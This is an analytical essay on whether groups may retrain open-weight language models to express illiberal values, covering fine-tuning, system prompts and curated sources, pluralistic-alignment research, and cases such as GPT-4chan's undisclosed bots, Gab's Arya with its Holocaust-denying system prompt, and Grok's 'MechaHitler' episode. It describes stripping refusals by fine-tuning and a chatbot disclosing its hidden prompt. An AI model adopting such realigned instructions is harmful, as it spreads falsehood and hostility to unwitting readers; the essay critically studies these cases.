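# Should communities be free to give AI models illiberal values?

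## Open models, community values and the problem of tolerance

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, cannot answer many ordinary questions without taking a moral position. People ask them whether a wife should obey her husband, how to discipline a child, or what to think of a neighbour's religion. The companies that train these models determine much of the answer in advance. But some companies publish their models for anyone to copy and alter, so a church, political party or movement that dislikes the built-in answers can train a copy to give its own. The result is a community model, whose answers reflect the norms of a particular group.

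Some groups hold illiberal norms, which deny certain people inside or outside the group equal liberty or standing. Philosophers have argued for centuries over how much illiberalism a tolerant society should put up with. AI developers who want their systems to serve people with different values now face the same question and have mostly not settled it.

In September 2025 the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson put a version of this question to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman had said that OpenAI's ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. Carlson objected that humanity's preferences are far from those of the average Middle American, and asked whether Altman would be comfortable with an AI that opposed gay marriage as much as most Africans do. "There's a version of that," Altman answered, according to The Singju Post's transcript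 (2025). He said users should be free to "have a problem with gay people", and that the AI should not call someone immoral or stupid if that is their considered belief, though it might offer another perspective.

Carlson had asked about the machine's views, but Altman answered about the user's. Elsewhere in the interview he described "absolute bounds" that OpenAI draws, a default for users who specify nothing, and a good deal of freedom in between. He also said he didn't think ChatGPT should be "for or against things", which is hard to reconcile with the weighted average, since an average of humanity's morals would oppose quite a lot. *I haven't had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched* (Roytburg, 2025) takes its title from Altman's remark about his insomnia. He told Carlson that he loses sleep less over the big moral decisions than over the small ones about a model's behaviour, because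 hundreds of millions of people talk to it. A company that offers everybody the same product has reason to worry about those decisions, but with an open model, no company stands between the model and its users to do so.

### How a community changes a model

A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training and determine what text the model produces in response to its input. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own computers and sells access to it, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the file so that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter it. A community that wants the model to have different values has three main ways to change them.

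Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The community collects examples, perhaps a few thousand questions paired with the answers its teachers would give, and trains the model further on them. This training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the approved answers become more probable. If the training goes well, the model also answers in the same spirit when asked questions the examples don't cover. The same procedure can remove refusals that the original developer trained in. The new weights are saved in the model file, so anyone who copies the file also gets the changes.

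A system prompt is a standing instruction that the operator places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user, such as "Answer as a counsellor faithful to this church." It takes minutes to write and does not change the model's weights. Operators can also use system prompts with closed models, but the company's own rules take precedence and the company can close the operator's account.

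An operator can also influence a model's answers by choosing the documents it draws on. Many systems respond to a question by searching a collection of documents and adding the best matches to the model's input. If the operator fills that collection with one party's press releases, the model will mostly give that party's account, even if it has no such leaning itself, and possibly without stating anything false.

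All of this counts as realignment, which means changing the values a model expresses. In practice, people combine the methods. Hobbyists and companies have realigned models for years, and well-known examples include GPT-4chan and the chatbots of the social network Gab.

A community that uses an open-weight model instead of a closed one gives up little in quality. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the lag at three months. The true gap may well be larger. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis that compared public and private tests, suggests that public tests understate it by almost a factor of two, which would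 make it nearly eight months. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months. Even eight months is a short lag. The community doesn't need powerful hardware either, since Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. And a model used for marriage counselling or primary-school tutoring hardly needs frontier capabilities. A group that finds closed companies' limits on values intolerable can therefore switch to an open model and still have a very good one.

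### Three kinds of pluralism

Research on pluralistic alignment, the effort to make models serve people with differing values, often starts from a taxonomy in *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). The taxonomy distinguishes three things people might mean when they call a model pluralistic.

An Overton-pluralistic model responds to a question with the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", political scientists' term for the opinions a public considers acceptable. If a father asks whether he should ever smack his son, the model presents the arguments of parents who smack, the arguments of those who oppose it, and the medical evidence.

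Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as some reference population would. If a quarter of a country's adults think a husband should have the last word at home, a model of that country should agree in about a quarter of its runs. A sociologist could use such a model to try out a questionnaire before paying for real respondents.

A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from the perspective it is given. Sorensen and colleagues call this perspective an attribute, which might be a culture, a school of thought or a single value, and the model's answer must be consistent with it or follow from it. For example, a student who asks how a Kantian would judge white lies gets an answer that a Kantian would recognise.

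Steerability is the difficulty for pluralists. An Overton-pluralistic answer presents an illiberal view alongside its rivals, and a distributional model expresses the view no more often than the population does. A steered model presents that view alone whenever anyone asks, and it is judged by how faithfully it does so. If a community teaches that women should not travel without permission, a model steered to that community's values fails under the definition of steerability if it softens the teaching.

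The case for steering is still good. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a model that can't be steered away from its developer's values is of little use to people who don't share them, and they cite evidence that many models lean male, White, American, liberal and wealthy. They also compared several models' answers, before and after alignment training, with people's answers to international opinion surveys, using a measure on which zero means identical distributions. For Google's Gemma 7B, alignment training increased the distance from American respondents from 0.36 to 0.52 and from Japanese respondents from 0.33 to 0.51. Aligned models tend to concentrate their answers on a few options where human respondents spread out, which alone increases the distance, so these figures don't measure liberal bias. But they give some support to a congregation that complains that the chatbot sounds like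 nobody it knows.

"A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" says that developers may want to disallow some attributes, such as hate speech, and calls for systems that can be "aligned to many attributes within an acceptable range". It acknowledges that whoever picks the attributes may pick them subjectively or arbitrarily. It doesn't say where the acceptable range ends, because it treats the question of to whom or to what a model should align as outside its purpose. The paper counts an answer as "reasonable" if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it, subject to further restrictions from above such as safety. Many illiberal norms have enough support to meet the population test, so only the restrictions from above could exclude them, and nobody has specified what those restrictions are.

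### How many people hold such norms

In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) gathered figures on this to argue against unbounded pluralism. They would hold every model to minimum standards, such as accuracy and honesty. Their figures come from older surveys and vary in quality.

UNICEF's work from 2014 implies that roughly 30% of adults worldwide, including majorities in some countries, think physical punishment is necessary to bring up a child properly. Parents may lawfully hit their children at home in more than 130 jurisdictions.

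UNDP's *Decade of Stagnation* (2023), a United Nations release that draws on the World Values Survey, reports that 25% of people worldwide think it justified for a man to beat his wife. UNDP's *GSNI 2023 technical note* (2023) explains that the index counts a respondent as biased for giving any answer above the lowest on the scale, so the 25% includes people who came very close to rejecting the practice outright. It is more accurate to say that a quarter of people would not rule it out. In older results from the same survey, 96% of women in Rwanda and about two-thirds in India called the practice justifiable, as KPBS (2015) reported. "Justifiable" is again a broad label, but these results show that the people a norm disadvantages can be among those who accept it.

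Kazeev and Phan cite surveys by the Pew Research Center in 2020, the Arab Barometer in 2019 and Kakumba in 2023, which found majorities, often very large ones, against accepting homosexuality across much of the Middle East, North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa and in parts of Eurasia. They put the total at well over two billion adults, but that figure adds up the national populations wherever the majority is hostile, so it includes dissenters and gay citizens. The legal count they take from Madrigal-Borloz (2023) is less debatable: 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex acts, and in about a dozen the death penalty is available in law or in practice. Altman told Carlson, when discussing assisted dying, that OpenAI respects different societies' laws and that he could imagine ChatGPT behaving differently from one country to the next. Applied generally, that principle would have ChatGPT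 defer to laws against gay sex, which he presumably doesn't want.

The apostasy figures, which need the most care, come from Pew Research Center's *The World's Muslims* (2013). In Egypt, 86% of the Muslims who wanted sharia as official law also favoured death for people who leave Islam, and commentators have repeatedly quoted that number as the view of all Egyptian Muslims. A better estimate for both Egypt and Pakistan is 64%, which appears in WWRN's *64 percent of Muslims in Egypt and Pakistan support the death penalty*. It is the share of Muslims who favoured sharia as official law multiplied by the share of that group who favoured the penalty. In Pakistan, these were 84% and about 76%. The estimate leaves out anyone who favours the penalty but not sharia as official law, so if anything it is too low. Pew also reports that most supporters of sharia, in Pakistan and many other countries,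 want it to apply only to Muslims, and that many Pakistani Muslims think it is good that non-Muslims can practise their religion freely. This tolerance is real, but it does little for apostates, because the dispute is over whether they are free to stop counting as Muslims.

Support for a husband's authority over his wife is found in rich and poor countries and across religions. In Ipsos' *International Women's Day 2026* (2026), a survey of 23,268 online adults in 29 countries, 21% agreed that a husband should have the final word on important decisions in his home. Agreement was highest in Indonesia, at 67%, and was 25% in the United States, 15% in Great Britain and 10% in Germany. The view is not obviously dying out, since 33% of Gen Z men across the 29 countries agreed, against 17% of Baby Boomer men. Almost a third of Gen Z men and 18% of Gen Z women also thought that a wife should always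 obey her husband, according to King's College London's *Almost a third of Gen Z men agree a wife should obey* (2026). One round of a survey cannot show whether these men will keep the opinion as they age, and an online sample misses people who are offline. But the view is common enough that a model-maker's ban on "fringe" views would not exclude it.

### What pluralism commits anyone to

The implications of such numbers depend on what pluralism means. Sorensen and colleagues include both political pluralism and value pluralism among their reasons for caring about the subject, and the two are easy to confuse.

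Value pluralism is the view that there are several genuine goods, such as loyalty, liberty, piety and fairness, that these goods conflict, and that they don't all reduce to a single one. Many of its defenders add that the goods have no common scale, so no quantity of one makes up for the loss of another. If they are right, there is no scale on which to take Altman's weighted average of moral views. Pluralism as a policy means that institutions let people live by different values instead of imposing one set on everyone. A devout believer who thinks there is exactly one true way of life may still favour this policy, for the sake of peace or because forced piety is worthless. Someone who accepts value pluralism can also want a fairly strict policy, because the existence of many goods doesn't mean that everything people value is one of them.

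Value pluralism alone does not establish that a community may train a model to teach that wives should obey their husbands. The community can fairly say that family unity and faithfulness are genuine goods and that secular liberals underrate them. But it must also explain why those goods should override a wife's liberty and why its leaders should be the ones to decide. Liberal critics who want to stop a group from building such a model must show that someone has the right to do so, as well as that the norm it teaches is bad.

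It also matters what the model does with the norm. A model tolerates a view when it helps the person who holds it without rebuking him. It endorses the view when it presents it to a user as true or right. It equips the holder when it produces something he can use to act on it, such as a lesson plan, a leaflet, or a script for confronting a disobedient daughter. A model can equip someone without endorsing his view. For example, a general-purpose assistant, offered to the whole public with no declared allegiance, may draft a speech against gay marriage at a user's request and assert nothing in its own voice. Altman's answer to Carlson addressed only toleration.

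Kazeev and Phan argue that there is no neutral middle on matters of substance, and that a product that simply accommodates the hundreds of millions of carers who believe in physical punishment thereby endorses it. That seems too quick. An assistant can help a father who holds this belief bring down a fever, and tell him when he asks that the medical evidence is against smacking, without endorsing the practice. Their argument is stronger when applied to tools. They give the example of *wasta*, the use of personal connections to get a job. An AI that helps people adapt to local hiring practices gives them the means to keep *wasta* going, whatever it says about fairness. Tools are also a natural concern for anyone who invokes Karl Popper's paradox of tolerance, the worry that a society that tolerates everything will allow intolerant people to destroy its tolerance.

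### Three cases

Community models are designed to go beyond toleration, some further than others. In the three invented cases compared below, the people who choose the model's values are different from the people who live with its answers. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that the useful question about any such system is whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and with what drawbacks. He distinguishes those a system acts for from those it affects.

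A conservative religious community made the marriage adviser by fine-tuning an open-weight model on its sermons and its counsellors' letters. Members use it for free, and it discloses whose teaching it follows. A woman writes that she has been offered a job in the next town and her husband opposes it. The adviser's reply is kind, cites scripture and tells her to defer to him. She is an adult and formally free to leave the community. Her husband can also use the adviser, and he may ask it how to persuade her.

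The school tutor runs on pupils' tablets in a network of religious schools. It teaches fractions, spelling and the water cycle well. When a thirteen-year-old asks about homosexuality, it teaches that homosexuality is a grave wrong. The parents, not the pupils, chose the school. In a network of any size, some pupils are gay, and all the pupils have learned from years of accurate lessons on subjects like fractions that the tutor is usually right.

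The news writer is a model used by a political party that regards one-sided reporting as a duty. The party did not change the model's weights but connected it to a collection of party statements and friendly coverage, from which it produces several hundred local stories a day. The individual sentences are mostly accurate, but opponents' replies never appear because the collection contains none. Unlike the adviser and the tutor, the news writer serves the general public, most of whom do not belong to the party, and the party's name appears in small type at the foot of the page.

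## Models that have already been tuned to an ideology

People have been building models that express the views of a religious or political group since at least 2022. The builders include a YouTuber, a political researcher, the owner of a far-right social network and the makers of religious apps, and only some of them belonged to the group in question. Reporters and researchers have documented fairly well how these models were built and what they wrote, but there is much less evidence about how they affected readers.

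### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, built the most notorious of these models as what he called a prank. The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, gives the fullest account. Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model, on an existing collection of discussions from 2016 to 2019 on /pol/, the "politically incorrect" section of the anonymous message board 4chan, where many users post racist, antisemitic and misogynist views. The collection held 3.3 million threads, according to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes 'Hate Speech Machine'* (2022), and 134.5 million posts, according to Mellor's *'This breaches every principle of human research ethics'* (2022). The model learned to predict how a thread would continue, so when it received a live thread it produced the sort of reply a regular user might have written.

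He then used the model to run nine bots on the board for 24 hours. They posted about 15,000 messages, which by Kilcher's count was more than a tenth of everything posted on /pol/ that day. Two such runs produced about 30,000 messages in total. None of the messages disclosed that a machine had written it. Users noticed that somebody who seemed to be in the Seychelles was posting in every thread, and some guessed that it was a government agent or a team. According to Mellor, empty messages exposed the bots. 4chan users often post a picture without any words, so the model had learned to produce messages with no text, but the bots couldn't attach pictures. After Kilcher switched them off, users continued to accuse each other of being bots.

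The model's output was as offensive as its training data. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, tried the public demo with harmless tweets. One reply was a single racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about the Rothschilds. Cramer told Vice that the restrictions on GPT-3, OpenAI's closed model, annoyed her, but she also pointed out that they were why Kilcher had to use GPT-J.

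GPT-4chan imitates how people on /pol/ talk, but it doesn't represent them as a community, because nobody there asked for it or had any say in it. In the vocabulary of Sorensen and colleagues, it is closest to a distributional model of a very unpleasant population. The marriage adviser is different because a community chose what it teaches, and the members know whose teaching it is.

Kilcher also claimed that training on 4chan had made the model more truthful. GPT-4chan scored slightly above GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. According to The Gradient, this means little. In the multiple-choice version, all three models do worse than random guessing because they learned the misconceptions from ordinary training text. Fine-tuning on a narrower collection probably made GPT-4chan forget some of them, which raised its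 score towards chance. Training on random strings would have raised it even more. In the free-answer version, an answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a bot can do quite well by answering a medical question with an irrelevant insult. The result shows a weakness in the test, which Kilcher has said was his point, and gives no reason to trust the model.

In June 2022 Percy Liang and Rob Reich, both of Stanford University, circulated a statement titled "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". By 5 July it had 360 signatures, including that of Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. Liang and Reich accepted that someone might reasonably train a model on toxic speech, for example to detect it. They objected that Kilcher had used his model to post some 30,000 hateful messages under false pretences, on a board they connected with the racist shooting in Buffalo that May.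 On this view, Kilcher was wrong to use the model as he did on those people, but the same model might be acceptable in a research laboratory.

The Gradient criticizes the release itself more strongly. More than 1,400 people downloaded the model before Hugging Face, the site that hosted it, cut off access, and by then others had posted copies elsewhere. Kilcher could have asked researchers to write to him for the model, as he did for the logs of the bots' conversations. He told critics that nobody had shown him a concrete instance of harm.

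### Fine-tuning by amateurs and by critics

Posters on 4chan soon made models for their own amusement. GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology, describes posts in which users adapted Meta's LLaMA model and the chatbot service Character.AI to create "Trinity", a racial caricature of a Black woman who fetishises white men, and "Antifa Patty", a vegan TikTok addict who labels most prompts racist or capitalist. Meta had meant LLaMA for approved researchers, but the weights leaked within days. Users shared these bots with each other as jokes about outsiders, and nobody would ask the bots for advice.

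Having a model's weights does not guarantee a working product. The message board 8kun, formerly 8chan, began training a chatbot on its own posts and offered it to paying subscribers. In early 2024, WIRED looked at a public list of the chatbot's answers and found them practically incoherent. The site's owner said he needed more time. Small Wars Journal's *FuehrerLLM* (2026) reports on a project to build a model devoted to Nazi ideology, which the intelligence analyst Sarah Womer discovered and described in February 2026. The project was still at an early stage, so it shows only what its developers intended to build.

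A person with some technical skill can tune a model to an ideology cheaply. David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand who studies political bias in language models, ran tests that placed ChatGPT left of centre. In early 2023 he built RightWingGPT to warn people how easily somebody could push a model the other way. He fine-tuned a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family on about 5,000 examples, drawing partly on conservative thinkers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton, and put the computing cost at under $300. Its answers defended free markets and traditional family life, and standard political questionnaires placed it on the right.

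He later added LeftWingGPT, trained on left-leaning magazines and authors, and DepolarizingGPT, trained on the work of a think tank that tries to reconcile the two camps. Each scored roughly where he intended, with DepolarizingGPT near the centre. A public website let visitors put a question to all three models and see the answers together, which gave a fair approximation of an Overton-pluralistic answer. Because the scores come from questionnaires with set options, they show that the training took hold but not how RightWingGPT would counsel a worried user over an hour. A conservative model is also not necessarily illiberal, and most of what RightWingGPT defended falls within ordinary party politics.

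Rozado made RightWingGPT without open weights, using OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, which kept the altered model on OpenAI's computers. When OpenAI retired its GPT-3 models in January 2024, the fine-tuned versions stopped working too. Nobody could disable the copies of GPT-4chan this way. *See How Easily A.I. Chatbots Can Be Taught to Spew Disinformation* (The New York Times, 2024) showed that the same experiment is just as easy with an open model, which nobody can retire. The newspaper's staff fine-tuned copies of a model from the French company Mistral on social-media posts, including posts from the right-wing network Parler, and asked the resulting chatbots about the protests then under way on American campuses.

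### Gab's chatbots

Gab is the closest example so far of an illiberal community with its own model. Andrew Torba founded it in 2016 as a free-speech social network, and it became popular with conspiracy theorists, Christian nationalists and far-right extremists, many of whom other platforms had banned. According to Thalen's *'Based AI'*, Torba called on fellow Christians to enter an "AI arms race" against ChatGPT and its rivals because every system Gab had tried had a liberal skew. Sorensen and colleagues take much the same complaint seriously.

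Gab AI opened in January 2024 and within weeks offered 91 characters, including Adolf Hitler, Donald Trump and the Unabomber Ted Kaczynski. WIRED reported that its default chatbot, Arya, responded to a request for its instructions with a system prompt that told it to believe "the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated", that climate change is a scam and that the 2020 election was rigged. The prompt also told it to treat the "great replacement", a conspiracy theory that white populations are being deliberately displaced, as a real phenomenon, and to always write "illegal aliens" instead of "undocumented immigrants". Models sometimes invent such prompts, but Arya's answers were consistent with this one. It said that Trump had won in 2020 and that climate change was a scam. The Hitler character called the genocide of the Jews a propaganda campaign, and a character described as "sassy and offensive"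 called it a hoax.

Almost all of Arya's instructions concern facts rather than values, such as whether the Holocaust happened as historians describe it or who won an election. Pluralism about values does not extend to facts like the number of people killed. Kazeev and Phan's minimum standard of accuracy would exclude most of the instructions without anyone having to judge Gab's morals. The rule about "illegal aliens" is different because it sets which of two loaded terms to use for the same people, and many newspapers have a house rule on that too.

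Torba told WIRED that his platform was unbiased because it "allows various views to be presented". This has a little truth to it, since Gab also built left-leaning characters, including Far-Left Helen, which said that Torba and his company promoted hate and bigotry. Users can also build characters with any outlook. But users who don't pick a character get Arya, so Gab's defaults matter about as much as the ones Altman said he loses sleep over. Torba also claimed to be gaining 100,000 users a week, but when asked for evidence he offered only his word as CEO.

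Nobody outside Gab seems to know which base model Arya uses, and WIRED could not find out in 2024. *Gab AI* (2025), a report by FCAS, an American foundation that campaigns against antisemitism, says at one point that Gab trained the model on its users' posts and at another that there is no public information about how Gab trained it. The second claim is safer. If the list that Arya gave WIRED is genuine, at least part of the ideology came from a system prompt, though Gab may also have fine-tuned an open model. So people who cite Gab as an example of what open weights lead to are guessing that Arya was built on them.

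Gab then took the chatbot to a much larger public on X, Elon Musk's social network. From 12 July 2025, X users could tag an account called Gab AI in a post and get a reply that everyone in the thread could read. FCAS counted more than 56,000 replies within a few weeks and over nine million views. About one in four replies touched on Jews, Israel or antisemitism, but that figure comes from a topic filter and does not mean that a quarter were antisemitic. The examples FCAS collected include a reply that disputed the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. People who open an account on Gab have a fair idea of what they are getting, but people who come across the bot's replies on X may have no idea who built it. They are in much the same position as readers of the party's news writer.

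Fandom Pulse's *X Bans Gab AI After It Gives Information On Bank Nationalization* reported that X banned the account soon afterwards, and quoted Torba directing users back to Gab's site. Fandom Pulse is a partisan newsletter that sided with Gab, so there is reason for some caution about its explanation of the ban.

Arya was still running in 2026, when Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan published the most systematic test of it, *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026). They work for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, and they compared ten chatbots on antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. For each subject, two analysts separately played a curious user, a user who was already convinced and a user who wanted to act, with up to ten prompts per conversation. This produced 18 conversations and 180 answers per chatbot. The analysts rated 162 of Arya's answers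 as high-risk, meaning that they at least clearly validated harmful beliefs or hostility. They classed 75.6% of the 180 answers as active encouragement or escalation, and in many of these Arya added conspiracy theories that the user had not asked for. The few answers that pushed back were responses to prompts about violence.

One weakness of the method is that analysts could depart from their script to press a chatbot further once it had validated something harmful, so they pressed the more compliant models harder. But only about one in 30 answers from the nine mainstream chatbots was high-risk, and differences in follow-up questions can hardly explain a gap that size. The study also included DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, which most often responded with a direct refutation and detailed guidance, so public weights alone do not make a chatbot behave like Arya. The study measured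 only text, and Dukić and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on how such conversations relate to what people later do.

### Instructions and source lists

Four days before Gab AI began replying to users on X, Grok, a far bigger chatbot on the same network, had made similar remarks. Musk, whose company xAI owns Grok, had complained that it was "parroting legacy media". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that xAI changed Grok's system prompt on 7 July 2025. The new prompt told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were substantiated. Users soon shared a reply in which Grok said electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

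On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", as the Antisemitism Research Center (2025), another campaigning body, recounts. xAI apologised and blamed a change in the code around the model, which it said had added instructions and left Grok prone to echo the extremist posts it was replying to. Torba called the outburst "glorious" and used it to advertise Arya.

Grok was a general-purpose assistant that its developer changed overnight, without its users asking for the change, so it is not a case of a community model getting out of hand. xAI presumably did not want the result either. Roose observes in *The chat-bot culture wars are here* that AI systems don't always follow instructions. This is as much a problem for a church with a system prompt as for Musk. An instruction meant to make a model less deferential to newspapers can also change its answers on subjects that the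 instruction's writer never thought about.

Truth Search AI illustrates the other cheap method, which is to select the sources a model draws on. Trump Media, the company behind Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, launched this search assistant in August 2025 using technology from the AI company Perplexity. Axios found that the assistant's answers drew on conservative outlets, most often Fox News, and Perplexity said the choice of sources was Trump Media's. Nobody reported any change to the underlying model. Yet when journalists asked about Trump's claims, the assistant's answers contradicted several of them, including the claim that the 2020 election was stolen.

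Something similar happened in the autumn of 2026 with America.gov, the US government's new portal. It is not a partisan product, but its chatbot is supposed to draw only on official government sources (Dellinger, 2026, *Trump Airbnb-ifies Government Services with AI-Powered America.gov*). IBTimes UK's *Trump 'Super Intelligent' AI Tool Stated Biden Won the 2020 Election* (2026) reports that the chatbot cited official records to confirm Biden's victory. It later became unavailable and reportedly stopped answering some political questions. Whatever the reason, restricting the chatbot's sources had not kept out an awkward fact, because the approved sources contained it.

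So a source list seems to work better for omitting facts than for contradicting them. Fox News has reported who took office in 2021, and a model that reads Fox News will find that report. The invented news writer only omits facts, so it would attract far less attention than a chatbot that denies the Holocaust.

### Religious chatbots

The religious chatbots that have drawn attention also rely mostly on instructions and texts. Magisterium AI, which the software company Longbeard launched in 2023, answers questions about Catholic teaching from a library of Church documents and cites the passages it uses. It has had no scandal like Gab's or Grok's. But if it is faithful to those documents, it should tell a user who asks whether women can become priests that the Church has no authority to ordain them. A rule that closes an office to women denies them equal standing in at least that respect. A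 model can therefore pass on an illiberal norm accurately, politely and with references, and most people, including many who reject the norm, would see nothing sinister in it. The marriage adviser is more like Magisterium AI than Arya, but it goes further because it tells a particular woman what to do about a particular job.

In early 2023 programmers released several Indian chatbots that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer in the voice of the god Krishna, based on the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture in which Krishna urges a reluctant warrior to fight. The magazine Rest of World tried them and found that some told users it was acceptable to kill if duty required it. This idea has a source in the text, but a teacher would explain the battlefield setting and centuries of commentary, while the bots gave only the conclusion to anyone who asked. No temple or school had commissioned them. A software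 engineer working on his own made the best-known one, so a defence of communities' freedom to shape their own models doesn't obviously cover it.

### Means and audiences

The table groups ten cases by means, counting Rozado's three models as one case and leaving out FuehrerLLM, which nobody is known to have used. Three involved altered weights that anyone could download, although the 4chan characters also relied partly on Character.AI. One involved a closed model that its owner let customers fine-tune. Four used only instructions or source lists, as far as anyone has reported, and in two the base model is unknown. The table includes only cases that attracted reporters, and there may be many other fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show how common each method is overall. A rule aimed only at open weights would have covered at least three of the ten cases, but not Grok, which had the largest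 audience.

| Case | Means | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan (2022) | Altered open weights (GPT-J) | /pol/ users who were not told, then anyone who downloaded it |
| 4chan's caricatures (2023) | Altered weights (leaked LLaMA), partly Character.AI | Other 4chan users |
| The New York Times' experiment (2024) | Altered open weights (Mistral) | Newspaper readers, as a demonstration |
| RightWingGPT and its counterparts (from 2023) | Closed model, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service | Readers of Rozado's research and visitors to a public website |
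| Gab's Arya and characters (from 2024) | Instructions; base model and any fine-tuning unknown | Gab's users, then the public on X |
| 8kun's chatbot (2024) | Training on the site's own posts; base model unknown | Paying subscribers |
| Grok (July 2025) | Instructions, changed by the developer | The general public on X |
| Truth Search AI (2025) | Source list | Truth Social's users |
| Krishna chatbots (2023) | Instructions and scripture, on the closed GPT-3 | Hindus and the curious |
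| Magisterium AI (from 2023) | Source list of Church documents | Catholics and people asking about Catholicism |

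## The view that every community may tune a model as it likes

Some writers think any group may realign a model to any norms it likes, liberal or illiberal, and that neither a company nor a state has the right to stop it. The programmer Eric Hartford argued in *Uncensored Models* (2023) that every demographic and interest group deserves its own model, because there is no one correct alignment and, even if there were, no reason it should be OpenAI's.

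People argue for this view based on freedom of association, the ownership of tools, distrust of AI companies, and the persistence of moral disagreement. These four arguments are best considered separately because they protect different people and fail in different cases.

### Freedom of association

Chandran Kukathas (2003), a political theorist, argues in *The liberal archipelago* that freedom of association is the fundamental principle of a free society. He starts from conscience. People have different ideas about what is good and right, and Kukathas (2001) had already argued in *Can a Liberal Society Tolerate Illiberal Elements?* that it is wrong to force one side's ideas on the other. People mostly follow their consciences with others, in a church or a village, so they must be free to form groups, and the groups must be free to set rules and enforce them on members. Anyone who can't accept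 the rules may leave.

Norton (2003), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains the book's title as a metaphor in which the liberal society is the sea and the associations are islands in it. The society is liberal because people can move between islands and start new ones, however strict life may be on each of them.

Most liberals would agree that freedom to associate and to leave is necessary, but Kukathas is unusual, Norton observes, in thinking it sufficient. His main opponent, the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka, values toleration because it helps people choose and revise their way of life. Kymlicka would therefore not tolerate a group that denies girls an education. Kukathas answers with the example of a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia, who knows little of the world beyond his locality and could hardly evaluate his beliefs against alternatives. But the fisherman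 has family and friends, takes pride in his skill and finds meaning in his religion. He may well have more interest in keeping his worldview than in having outsiders challenge it.

This is why Kukathas gives the state no mandate to liberalize anyone. He rejects the question many political philosophers begin with, which values "we" should promote through government, because he doesn't think promoting values is the state's job. Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005) applies his theory to religious groups that keep women at home. A state that ended the practice would force the believers to act against their consciences. Women who object keep their liberty as long as they may leave. Kukathas acknowledges that leaving can be hard, but writes that "the magnitude of the cost does not affect the freedom". Critics attack this step more than any other, and Baccarini and Perhat (2021) argue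 in *Living According to Conscience* that his theory fails to protect the consciences it is meant to protect.

Robert Nozick had proposed something similar in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He defended a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and does little else, and described it as a framework in which people could try out any utopia they liked. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that a community inside the framework may demand far more of its members than the state could, provided they consent. Nozick thought that perhaps no community would choose to be libertarian. But he said the framework suits "almost all" utopian visions, not all, because it excludes those based on force and domination.

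Neither man was writing about chatbots, but the theory is easy to apply to them. A church that tunes a model on its sermons is deciding what its members will hear in its name, as it does when it writes a catechism. Under the theory, though, the church isn't entitled to anyone's help. Kukathas denies that minority groups have special rights, so he would presumably let OpenAI refuse to build the church's model and let a website refuse to host it. If Hartford uses "deserves" to mean that somebody must supply the model, he needs a further argument.

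The example of the Amish makes this position more attractive than it may sound at first. Peter McCluskey uses it to criticize OpenAI, which had tried to train GPT-4 not to assume that marriage is between a man and a woman. The Amish shun people for unrepentant gay sex, but McCluskey thinks any civilized world ought to tolerate Amish culture. He benefits quite directly from American recognition of same-sex marriage, and thinks it important that anyone be able to move to a society that accepts something like it. But he sees shunning as a tool the Amish need to preserve their way of life, and distinguishes it from hatred.

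The example works because shunning consists of things that everybody is entitled to do, such as declining to have dinner with a neighbour. If an Amish family may shun a son, a model that advises them to do so seems no worse than a minister who gives the same advice.

Still, acts that liberal rules permit can add up to something terrible. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) imagines a private association whose members ostracize one family, and then ostracize any white person who refuses to join in. This produces a stable, apartheid-like order even though everybody has followed liberal rules. Norton (2015), in *Rationalism, pluralism and freedom*, would separate such cases by asking who holds power. He sees no real injustice when an Australian church refuses to marry gay couples or a gay bar excludes straight men, because the people they turn away have many other options. But he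 would accept state action in a society dominated by racist institutions. The Amish pass this test easily, since there are few of them and many other people to associate with. Kukathas can't readily use the test, though, because he holds that how much people would lose by leaving a group makes no difference to their freedom.

### Ownership of one's tools

Hartford's other main argument is "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He compares a model to a toaster, a car, a lighter and a knife. He argues that whoever lawfully acquires a tool gets to decide what it does. On this view, a model on someone's own machine is a tool, so its owner decides, and a developer who trained it to refuse a request has no more say over its use than a knife maker has over the use of a knife.

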